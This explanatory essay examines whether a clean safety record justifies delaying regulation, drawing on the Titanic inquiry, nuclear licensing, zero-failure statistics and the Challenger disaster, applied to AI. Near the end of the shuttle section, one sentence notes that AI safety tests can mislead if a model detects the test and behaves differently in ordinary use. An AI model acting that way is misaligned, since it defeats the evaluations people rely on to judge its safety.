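# Acting before the first disaster: building codes, nuclear regulation and the argument from no prior incident

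## The claim that no disaster yet means no need to act

The argument from no prior incident is the inference that because a disaster has never happened, we need not act against it now. People tend to make it when someone proposes a safety rule for a technology whose record is good, or merely short. They have used it about ocean liners and, in the last few years, about advanced artificial intelligence. Critics usually respond by citing building codes and nuclear licensing, where the law makes people prepare for failures that have never occurred. The strength of that response depends on how much a clean record proves and on the drawbacks of acting before there is more evidence.

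Sir Alfred Chalmers, nautical adviser to the Board of Trade from 1896 to 1911, gave one of the plainest statements of the argument. The Board set safety rules for British merchant ships. Its table of required lifeboats dated from 1894, and the top class covered ships of 10,000 tons and upwards. The *Olympic*, sister ship of the *Titanic*, came to more than 45,000 tons. After the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, with about 1,500 deaths, counsel at the official inquiry asked Chalmers why nobody had changed the table in 18 years. In the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Testimony of Sir Alfred Chalmers*, he answered that he had studied the casualties, found this kind of shipping the safest mode of travel in the world, and thought the state should not impose rules on it "as long as the record was a clean one". He also cited stronger hulls, agreed routes that avoided ice, wireless, and his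 belief that a crew could not quickly handle more than about sixteen boats. But he kept returning to the safety record. Asked in the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Testimony of Sir Alfred Chalmers, cont* whether he would want boats for everyone if the decks could hold them, he said no, because the trade had enjoyed "absolute immunity from loss".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a reply based on reactor licensing when he spoke in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), Russell said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year, while some AI companies publicly put the chance of human extinction from their technology at 10 to 20%. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50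 million". Dividing 10 to 20% by one in 10 million gives only one to two million, and even the 60 or 70% that he had heard from some engineers gives six or seven million. He was also comparing a yearly limit with a probability that has no stated period. His argument does not depend on the exact factor, however, because the operator of a new reactor has to show that the design meets the regulator's requirement, and the absence of a past meltdown is not enough to get a licence. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reported that a former safety lead at OpenAI drew the same comparison in October 2026 and asked for "layers of redundancy" in the release of the most advanced models.

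Chalmers was talking about what had happened, while Russell was talking about what a builder must prove. "It has never happened" can stand for at least three different arguments, and a good reply to one may not address the others at all.

### Some terms, and a bridge

Suppose a county opens the first road bridge of a new type, with a deck far lighter than any engineer has used before. Heavy traffic suspended over a river is a hazard, meaning something that can cause harm, however likely or unlikely that harm is. Risk is the probability of a harm together with its size. If the bridge has a one in 10,000 chance of collapsing in any year and a collapse would kill 40 people, the expected toll is 0.004 deaths a year. A footbridge with a one in 1,000 chance of collapsing and four people on it has the same expected toll. A record with no collapses is evidence only about the probability of a collapse,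 and doesn't change the number of people one would kill.

Exposure is the number of uses, hours or years in which a failure could have occurred. If five such bridges have each been open for four years and none has fallen, the county has a zero-event record of 20 bridge-years. But if the light deck's weakness is that it twists in a severe gale, and no severe gale has blown, the bridges have had no exposure to that particular failure, however many lorries have crossed.

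Suppose an inspector finds a crack in one of a bridge's hangers, the vertical cables that hold up the deck. If a broken hanger would throw its load onto its neighbours, and they might then break in turn, the crack is a precursor, meaning a lesser failure or near miss that shares part of the path to a disaster. A chipped parapet is not a precursor, because it shares no part of that path. People disagree about the cases in between, such as a hanger that engineers deliberately load in a laboratory until it snaps. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* discusses the equivalent case in AI. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment (AI acting against its makers' intentions) in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. It argues that the high-profile incidents all came from models under test, and compares these to test flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits.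 On that view, a test failure is useful to the designer but is weak evidence about the product in service. Someone who thinks the product would fail along the same path will still count the test failure as a precursor.

The hardest choice is the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability for a new one. The county's engineer could count all road bridges, which very rarely collapse. She could count only the five light-decked bridges, all of them recently built. Or she could count first attempts at a new type of structure, which would probably give a higher failure rate. She can't tell from the bridge's own record which count to use.

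The choice of which past warnings to compare with warnings about AI can decide the answer, even if the facts about AI stay the same. Marc Hyden, in R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, written in September 2026, compares them with the Mayan calendar's supposed end of the world in 2012 and a forecast that he attributes to the climate activist Greta Thunberg. Neither came true, and Hyden proposes that companies regulate themselves. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* instead uses panics about new technology, and recalls the scribes who wrecked early printing presses. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post that treats the argument as an induction from failed prophecies, includes a list by Will Petillo of warnings backed by many relevant experts, such as those about the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war. Petillo thinks these dangers were real and that people averted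 them, wholly or partly, by acting, though he compiled the list from memory and admits that it is informal.

### The evidential argument

This is the version that most people hear in the slogan. Applied to the bridge, it runs:

1. Bridges of this type have stood for a certain exposure, and none has collapsed.
2. If collapse were likely, that much exposure would probably have produced one.
3. Future use will resemble past use.
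4. So the probability of collapse is low.
5. A probability that low does not justify the cost of acting now.

Chalmers relied heavily on the assumption that the future would resemble the past. He told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that enough lifeboats for a 10,000-ton ship were enough for a 50,000-ton ship "for all practical purposes", and he offered the record of the trade as proof. Yet he conceded that the *Olympic* was "rather a jump", at some 45,000 tons compared with about 31,000 for the largest ships before her.

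The argument succeeds only if three conditions hold. There must have been enough exposure for the lack of disasters to be informative, and statistics can determine how much is enough. The exposure must also have been of the right kind, so a bridge must have stood through gales as well as carried lorries. Finally, the count of past failures must be the best evidence available. Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) disputes that the third condition holds. It accepts that nobody has statistics on a first-time disaster but argues that some such disasters are still predictable. Its example is Mount St. Helens, where geologists were reasonably confident of an eruption after more than a century of quiet. The geologists had dated the deposits of earlier eruptions, so they did have a record of sorts, which weakens the example a little. Similarly, a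 bridge engineer can calculate that a deck will twist itself apart at a given wind speed without having seen it happen.

A low probability of disaster does not by itself show that there is no need to act, because that also depends on how bad the harm would be and how burdensome the precaution is. The limit of one in 10 million a year in Russell's reactor comparison makes sense only if some harms are bad enough to guard against even when they are very unlikely. Smaller harms can also justify action if they are likely enough. GZERO Media doubts that AI will end civilisation but still wants regulation because of smaller harms that it considers much more likely.

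### The practical argument

Someone can believe that the new bridge is quite likely to fall and still oppose a rule about it because they think nobody yet knows what the rule should require.

1. A useful rule tells builders what to do, and writing one requires knowledge of how the thing fails.
2. With a new technology, that knowledge comes mainly from incidents.
3. There have been no incidents of the relevant kind.
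4. A rule written in ignorance may miss the real danger, and may be hard to undo.
5. So regulators should wait.

The economist John Cochrane is a prominent defender of this view about AI. *Cochrane's Law*, an admiring commentary on one of his essays, gives the essay's central conclusion as no regulation until we have experience of what the technology does and what harm it might do. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, objected that SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill on the largest AI models, would set a precedent for regulating "almost entirely speculative risks". Ball later told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that regulation invites path dependency, where early choices constrain later ones, and that premature rules could bring about the outcomes their drafters feared. In the bridge example, a county might react to general unease about light decks by requiring thicker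 hangers. If the real weakness is twisting, the county has spent its money in the wrong place and every later designer has to work around the hanger rule.

Chalmers also made a version of this argument to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry. An advisory committee had recommended a test of seamanship for deckhands. He said the Board did nothing about it because nobody had ever brought it a case of inefficiency, and the Marine Department thought a written standard of efficiency was impossible anyway.

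The argument holds only if incidents teach something that can't be learned any other way. If wind tunnels, scale models or calculation can show how a deck fails, the county need not wait for a collapse. The argument also assumes that early rules are hard to repeal, since a rule that a legislature can easily repeal does limited damage. And it has to apply to every kind of rule, which may be the hardest condition to meet. The Center for AI Policy points out that not knowing what to require is no objection to requiring information. A government could ask developers how many chips they use in training and what they spend on cybersecurity, and require them to report serious safety incidents. The county could likewise order strain gauges on the bridge without any theory of how it will fall. Ball seems to allow for something of this sort. He opposed SB 1047 but supports its successor, SB 53, which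 mostly makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### The historical argument

Defenders of waiting also appeal to the record of technology in general.

1. Bridges, ships and aircraft were dangerous at first and are now very safe.
2. They became safe because things failed and engineers corrected what had failed.
3. Rules written in advance contributed little, or got in the way.
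4. The new technology is like these.
5. So the way to make it safe is to use it and fix what breaks.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued along these lines in 2023. He said nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one, and yet "turbo jets were eventually made incredibly reliable and safe", as 21st Century Chronicle reported. Gizmodo carried a second version that year, which compared regulating AI now to regulating jet airlines before their invention. The second version is the practical argument, about how little regulators can know. The two arguments are easy to mix up, and Cochrane's essay also combines them. In the conclusion, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, Cochrane says that society will adapt to AI "as we always have", through competition and through institutions that "detect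 and remedy problems as they occur". Chalmers, who wanted as few state requirements as possible and the most discretion for shipowners, told the inquiry that the merchant fleet had been built up this way.

Learning by trial and error works only if the errors are small enough that people survive to study them. Investigators have to notice the errors and be able to trace their cause, and the correction has to arrive before the same fault has spread through every bridge in the country. The argument also assumes that trial and error made aircraft and bridges safer. If advance rules accounted for much of the improvement, these examples support acting before a disaster.

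This argument also fits poorly with the evidential argument, which treats the absence of failures as good news. If technologies are supposed to become safe through lessons from failures, one with no incidents has not yet gone through that process. Someone could hold both views by saying that small failures will come and large ones will not, but they would have to defend that further claim about the technology.

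### Rules written after deaths and rules written before

Critics of aviation regulators have long complained of a "tombstone" pattern, in which a safety rule arrives only after enough people have died for lack of it. Lifeboat rules for ships followed this pattern. In 1887 a parliamentary committee under Lord Charles Beresford advised that ships should carry some form of lifesaving accommodation for everyone on board, as a speaker reminded the Commons in Hansard (1912), but the rules that followed did not require this for the largest liners. Lord Mersey, who led the *Titanic* inquiry, censured the Board of Trade for failing to keep its rules up to date, and Parliament was debating them six months after the sinking. The need for lifeboats was already known, but the deaths increased the pressure to act. Some people expect AI regulation to follow the same course. Stuart Russell said in February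 2026 that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might prompt governments to regulate AI, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*.

Anticipatory regulation means imposing rules before the harm they address has occurred. A county regulates this way when it requires the designer of a bridge with a light deck to test a model in a wind tunnel before the first car crosses. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, from September 2026, Russell gives the familiar examples of aeroplanes and medicines, which a company cannot sell until it has met safety requirements. He calls this a barrier across the track, rather than a marshal waving a flag to slow the cars down.

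Most real regimes act before a disaster on some risks and only after one on others. When Lord Mersey asked Chalmers whether the Board waited for a disaster or took steps first, Chalmers answered that it took steps first, "when the ship is being built". That was a fair answer for hulls, because a surveyor had to find a liner's hull sufficient for its purpose before the ship could get its passenger certificate. But in the same years, the same department based its lifeboat requirements on the record of past casualties.

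A safety rule can respond to one disaster and also be a precaution against the next. If a light-decked bridge falls in a gale, for example, the county may then require a wind test for all the others. American law began to require evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale in 1938, the year after a poisonous liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people. Nuclear power acquired some of its institutions before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and others after it, as Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, recounts in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957, more than two decades before that accident. The American industry founded its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, within months of it, in December 1979, and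 improvements to reactor design and training followed Chernobyl.

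## How much safety a record without failures can prove

The county with five light-decked bridges had 20 bridge-years of use and no collapses. Even if those years are a fair sample of the future, a record that short can't rule out a 14% chance of collapse per bridge per year. To show that the chance is below one in 10,000, the county would need about 30,000 bridge-years without a collapse, which would take its five bridges 6,000 years.

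### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial (a parachute drop, an operation, a year of a bridge's life) has the same unknown probability p of failing, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't reject solves

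(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. They state the rule for n above 30.

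If a manufacturer tests 300 parachutes and all of them open, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/300, or 1%. A design that fails once in 100 drops would pass this test about 5% of the time. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, the manufacturer would have to drop 300,000 parachutes without a failure.

The 95% means that if p were above 3/n, a record without failures would occur less than one time in 20. People often misread it as the probability that p is below 3/n. Working out how probable it is that the parachutes are safe also requires an estimate of how safe they were likely to be, made without using the record of drops.

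### Four years without a catastrophe

By late 2026, AI chatbots had been in wide use for about four years. If a technology causes catastrophes at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is e^(−4λ). That chance is 5% when λ is about 0.75. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53%. So four years without a catastrophe can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that a catastrophe next year is more likely than not.

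Counting uses instead of years, as a defender of the technology might suggest, doesn't change the yearly limit. If people use the technology a billion times a day, four years contain about 1.5 trillion uses, and the limit is about two catastrophes per trillion uses. The next year will contain 365 billion uses, so the limit for that year is still about 0.75 catastrophes. If use doubled that year, the limit would double too.

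The 53% is an upper limit, and the true figure may be far lower. "It hasn't happened yet" is a fair reply to a forecast of imminent disaster, but a poor one to a warning about a small yearly risk. Someone who expected a 50% chance of catastrophe every year should have given four clean years only one chance in 16, and now has good reason to abandon that view. Someone who feared a 2% chance would have expected four clean years 92% of the time and has learned almost nothing from them, although 2% a year adds up to about one chance in three over 20 years.

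### From a limit to a forecast

In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace used the sunrise to work out a forecast from an unbroken record. His rule of succession starts by treating every success rate s between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is the integral of s^(n+1) divided by the integral of s^n, which comes to

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

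For the parachutes this is 301/302, so the next one has about a 0.33% chance of failing. For the four-year-old technology it is 5/6, so the chance of catastrophe next year is one in six. The starting assumption is odd in both cases. For the parachutes, it means expecting half of them to fail before any have been tested.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, applied the rule to software methods. If a company's method has produced five sufficiently reliable systems in five attempts, the chance that the sixth will be good enough is 6/7, which is far too low for anything that controls an aircraft. They then derived a forecast for a system that runs continuously:

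1. The system fails at an unknown constant rate of λ per hour, so the chance of no failure in t0 hours is e^(−λt0).
2. A gamma distribution describes what the observer believes about λ before the test (the "prior"). Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), and its mean is a/b. Roughly, a works like a number of failures already seen and b like a number of hours already watched.
3. Multiplying the prior by e^(−λt0) gives another gamma distribution, with the same a and with b + t0 in place of b. This is the convenience of the gamma form, because clean hours simply add to b.
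4. Averaging over the updated distribution gives the chance of surviving a further t hours, [(b + t0)/(b + t0 + t)]^a.

An observer with no prior knowledge might seem to need an a and b close to zero. But when the test has produced no failures, that choice leaves a distribution that doesn't add up to one and can't forecast anything. Littlewood and Strigini instead treated every rate as equally likely, which corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. The chance of surviving a further t hours is then

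t0/(t0 + t)

This probability is one half when t equals t0. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and one chance in 11 of lasting another 10,000. The four-year-old technology has an 80% chance of going one more year without a failure and a 50% chance of going four more.

### One failure in a billion hours

Under American aviation guidance, critical aircraft systems should have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion (10^9) flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend this requirement with the example of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years. A system that just met the requirement would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in the fleet over that period. The figure implies some 100 million flight hours, or about nine hours a day for each aircraft. The requirement is not excessive,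 since each aircraft carries many critical systems and each could add a similar risk.

Testing can't show that a system meets it. By the formula above, an observer without prior knowledge needs a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of a billion more, and one machine would take 114,000 years to run that long. The rule of three requires three billion hours, which the fleet of 1,000 aircraft, flying its normal schedule, would take about 900 years to accumulate. Even a 30-year service life without a failure would fall short by a factor of 30.

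Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, independently reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter requirement, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that with 10,000 copies of the system on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. Fixing bugs during testing didn't make the method practical either. Extrapolating from an experiment on real programs, they estimated that for one program, finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet the requirement would alone take 340,000 years.

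Slow systems are an exception because testers can skip the idle time between inputs. If software acts once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers can run the equivalent of a billion ten-hour missions in 16 days. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, which leaves no idle time to skip.

Littlewood and Strigini examined whether prior knowledge could make up for too little testing. They set an easier target, an even chance that a system would run for a million hours without failing, and assumed a test of 1,000 hours without a failure. In one of their examples, the test raises an observer's belief that the system will last a million hours to 50% only if that belief was already 46%. Nearly all of the final confidence therefore has to come from something other than the test, such as analysis of the design or experience with similar products. They thought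 that such evidence could support only modest claims about complex software.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded 20 years later that the basic message was still valid. Requirements had become stricter in the meantime. The shutdown system for a reactor then proposed for Britain had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for the equivalent system at the Sizewell B plant. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but it was now uncertain whether the simulation was faithful and whether the checking program recognised every wrong answer. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a universal numerical limit, although some readers had assumed they had. How much anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

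### When the limit is too pessimistic

Other statisticians think the rule of three makes a clean record look worse than it is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss dyes that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old dye caused a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients. Doctors gave a new one to 167 patients and saw no reactions. The rule of three puts the new dye's risk at up to 1.8%, or 12 times the old one's, though few radiologists would have thought such a high risk plausible beforehand.

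Supposedly neutral priors give upper limits for the dye anywhere between almost zero and 1.8%, depending on which one the analyst picks. Winkler and colleagues prefer an informative prior, which includes what people already know. They started with an expected risk of 0.15% and a 95% probability that the risk was under 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the expected risk fell to 0.022% and the upper limit to 0.11%.

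That is a large drop for so little evidence. If the new dye were as risky as the old one, there would still be about a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. An informative prior can determine the result even when it is a better choice than a neutral one, and here the drop comes mostly from the prior's shape. Most of its weight was on risks close to zero, with a little on high risks that the clean record then made unlikely.

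Their second example is harder to dispute. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Estimating the false positive rate with the rule of three gives her less than a 2% chance of having the disorder, while their informative prior gives 5.3%. Assuming a high false positive rate seemed cautious, but it made her risk look too low.

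Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object that decision-makers usually want a best estimate, whereas the rule of three gives a worst case. For n tests without a failure, they propose 2/(5n), which approximates the estimate that keeps the largest expected error as small as possible. The rule's pessimism compounds when probabilities are multiplied. If a disaster requires three independent safeguards to fail together, and each has passed 100 tests, multiplying the three rule-of-three limits gives a probability about 420 times higher than multiplying three of their estimates.

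One of their own examples shows the opposite danger, of reading too much into a record without failures. Nationally, about 1% of sepsis cases ended in an avoidable death. One hospital changed its procedures and then had no avoidable deaths in 50 patients. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 6%, so it can't show an improvement. Their formula gives 0.8%, which they think suggests the hospital did improve. But if the risk had stayed at 1%, the hospital would still have had about a 60% chance of seeing no avoidable deaths in 50 patients, so the 0.8% may be a sensible guess but is hardly evidence that the new procedures work.

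The methods give these figures for the two clean records above (2/(5n) is a stretch for only four trials):

| Method | Next parachute fails | Catastrophe in the fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper limit) | 1% | 53% |
| Littlewood and Strigini, no prior knowledge | 0.33% | 20% |
| Laplace's rule of succession | 0.33% | 17% |
| Quigley and colleagues, 2/(5n) | 0.13% | 10% |

### Assuming the worst about what is unknown

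Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to use prior knowledge without assuming more than the assessor knows. The assessor states only a belief that he or she can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that this system meets its design goal". Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars. American drivers in 2013 had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least that safe requires 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour (Strigini, 2021).

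An assessor who has good engineering evidence beforehand needs far fewer failure-free miles. Suppose simulations and checks of the safety systems have already made the assessor 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is only just worse than a human. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double them, which takes 69 million failure-free miles. An assessor who starts only 10% sure has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles, well above the rule-of-three figure.

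This kind of caution can greatly increase the number of tests needed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) asked how many demands software must handle without failure to justify a 99% chance that it will handle the next 46 correctly. Under Laplace's assumption that all failure rates are equally likely, the answer is 4,602. If the assessor keeps only a coarse outline of that assumption and takes the worst case for the rest, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000. Salako and Muhammad still consider it often infeasible to demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

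Passing more tests can even reduce confidence in software. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, considered an assessor who suspects that the tests may not be independent. The assessor's confidence rises with the first successes, but it falls once the run is so long that the assessor must seriously consider whether the tests are too easy or the checker is missing failures. The decline doesn't occur if the assessor gives enough weight from the start to the possibility that the software has no faults, since perfect software would also pass every test.

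### Where a clean record is strong evidence, and where it is weak

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a given limit requires failure-free exposure of about three divided by that limit. By 2014 the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights. If a particular fault had never occurred in those flights, the limit on its probability would be about one in 20 million per flight, and an airline could reasonably rely on that. For a new type with 1,000 test flights free of the fault, the limit would be 0.3% per flight, which no airline would accept for a fatal fault.

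Regulators nevertheless approve new aircraft types. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that they rely on confidence that the software has no dangerous fault at all. If inspection and analysis justify 99% confidence in that, the chance that the software never fails dangerously is at least 99%, however many flights follow. For the remaining 1%, the possibility that it does have such a fault, regulators rely on the record without failures and extend it in short steps. Test flights support six months of service with a small fleet, and those six months support the next six with a larger one. Short steps help because, by the formula t0/(t0 + t), the chance of surviving a further tenth of the time already survived is 91% even without prior knowledge. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future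 safety from past safe operation*, propose a similar staged rollout for self-driving cars. The first passengers and bystanders still face a risk that nobody has measured, and the 99% figure depends on the quality of the analysis.

The calculations also assume that future use resembles past use, and even a small doubt about this can mean much more testing. Suppose the self-driving company has driven its 69 million clean miles in one city and wants to move to another. Zhao and colleagues found that an assessor who is 99% sure the new city is no more dangerous should ask for another 19 million clean miles there, while one who is 80% sure should ask for 170 million. Collecting more evidence from the old setting has limited value. In a worked example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raised confidence about the new one only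 from 84% to 90%, and the gain was levelling off.

Chalmers's clean record included too little exposure from similar ships to show that the *Titanic* was safe. The *Olympic* had been in service for less than a year when the *Titanic* sailed, and the rest of the record came from smaller ships. The record might have been enough evidence for those smaller ships and for an accident that kills a few people.

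The more people a single failure could kill, the lower the acceptable failure rate and the longer the failure-free record needed to demonstrate it. Demonstrating Russell's reactor limit of one failure in 10 million years would take 30 million reactor-years without a failure, and nuclear power's record already includes meltdowns.

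## Why a clean record can mislead

All these calculations assume that the next trial will resemble the past ones and that any failure would have been noticed. NASA's managers relied on both assumptions when they launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986.

### A colder launch than any before

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle. On the 25th flight, *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Ignition bent the joint slightly open within a fraction of a second, so the rubber had to spring back fast enough to fill the gap.

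Cold rubber springs back slowly. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, measured this in 1985 to find out whether the second ring could seal the joint if the first one leaked. They squeezed a ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart roughly as far and as fast as a joint opens. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the ring stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F and lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The coldest joints on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), while *Challenger*'s were at 31°F, just below freezing.

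Thiokol at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. One of its engineers, Robert Ebeling, later recalled that "we were way below our data base". Thiokol's management reversed the advice, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision never knew about the original advice.

The data from earlier shuttle flights contained a warning about cold. On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, managers compared the temperatures of the flights on which hot gas had damaged a seal, and saw no pattern across the range of 53°F to 75°F. But they left out the flights without damage. In the type of joint that failed on *Challenger*, gas had damaged seals on all four flights at 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

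The cold flights also all came after NASA raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, and the higher pressure tended to blow holes in the putty shielding the rings. But the pattern persists among the 15 flights after that change. According to the Commission's list of flights, gas reached the seals on all four cold flights and on two of the 11 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the six damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about one in 90.

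Even in warm weather, 24 flights without a loss would have been weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the loss rate at 3/24, or one in eight flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' figure, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. At the engineers' figure, there was still a 79% chance of 24 flights without a loss. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should have been only 56% confident in the managers' figure after those flights.

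A later NASA study estimated a higher early risk than either group had. According to collectSPACE, it put the risk at one in nine for each of the first nine flights and one in ten for each of the next 16, including *Challenger*'s last. At those odds, NASA had about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss. NASA may have been lucky, or the study may have overestimated the risk. We can't tell which from the 24 flights, because both estimates are within the limit of one in eight.

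The managers would have estimated a higher risk if they had used the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. According to Feynman, NASA's range safety officer found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights had failed, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring the rate to just under one in 100. Each figure would double for the shuttle because it had two boosters. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets carried no people. This difference matters because engineers inspect crewed vehicles more carefully, but inspection reduces risk only if people fix the faults, and NASA had not fixed the joint.

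New designs fail more often than mature ones. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, report that new launch vehicles have failed much more often on their early flights than analysts predicted. The predictions are usually for a mature vehicle, after testing and service have removed many of its early faults.

The shuttle's record was still fair but limited evidence about another warm launch. The managers mistakenly applied it to a cold launch. Safety tests of AI can mislead in a similar way if a model detects the test and behaves differently in ordinary use.

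### Warnings that people got used to

The 24 flights look clean only if we count nothing but the loss of a vehicle as failure. The boosters' designers had expected hot gas never to touch the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them by 0.053 inches, and nobody mentioned it at the formal review before the next flight. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, so NASA accepted the erosion and kept flying.

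In April 1985, gas eroded a sealing ring in a booster's nozzle joint by 0.171 inches, and the ring never sealed. The backup ring held, though gas had eroded it too. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, imposed a "launch constraint", which was supposed to make reviewers deal with the problem before any further flight, but he then waived it for the next six flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and Thiokol had raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable as the damage grew.

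The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in a book published on the accident's tenth anniversary, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes. People see a departure from what the design predicts, find a reason to accept it, and fly safely. The safe flight then becomes a precedent for accepting the next departure, which may be slightly larger. Vaughan thought that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules and that this could happen without anyone being reckless.

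Some officials thought the damage to the space shuttle's O-rings was reassuring. Erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the rings to a bridge beam designed to hold three times the expected load without cracking. If ordinary traffic cracks the beam a third of the way through, he argued, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

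Feynman found something similar in the shuttle's main engines. American aviation regulators treated a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA had begun to count only blades that broke right through. That change produced the clean record, because "with this definition no engine has yet failed". Feynman allowed that the new definition might be safe if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them.

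Precursors also provide far more information about risk than a count of disasters that is still zero. On seven of the 23 flights whose boosters NASA recovered, gas reached the seals in the type of joint that later failed. If one such event in 30 led to a disaster, the risk from this fault alone would be about one in 100 per flight, which was the engineers' figure for the whole shuttle. For the managers' figure of one in 100,000 to be right, no more than one such event in about 30,000 could lead to a disaster, and nobody had evidence that the rate was close to that low.

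Flying safely didn't remove the fault either. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA analysis made after 30 years of flights, Hamlin (2011) concluded that the shuttle had not become appreciably safer over its first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main sources of risk.

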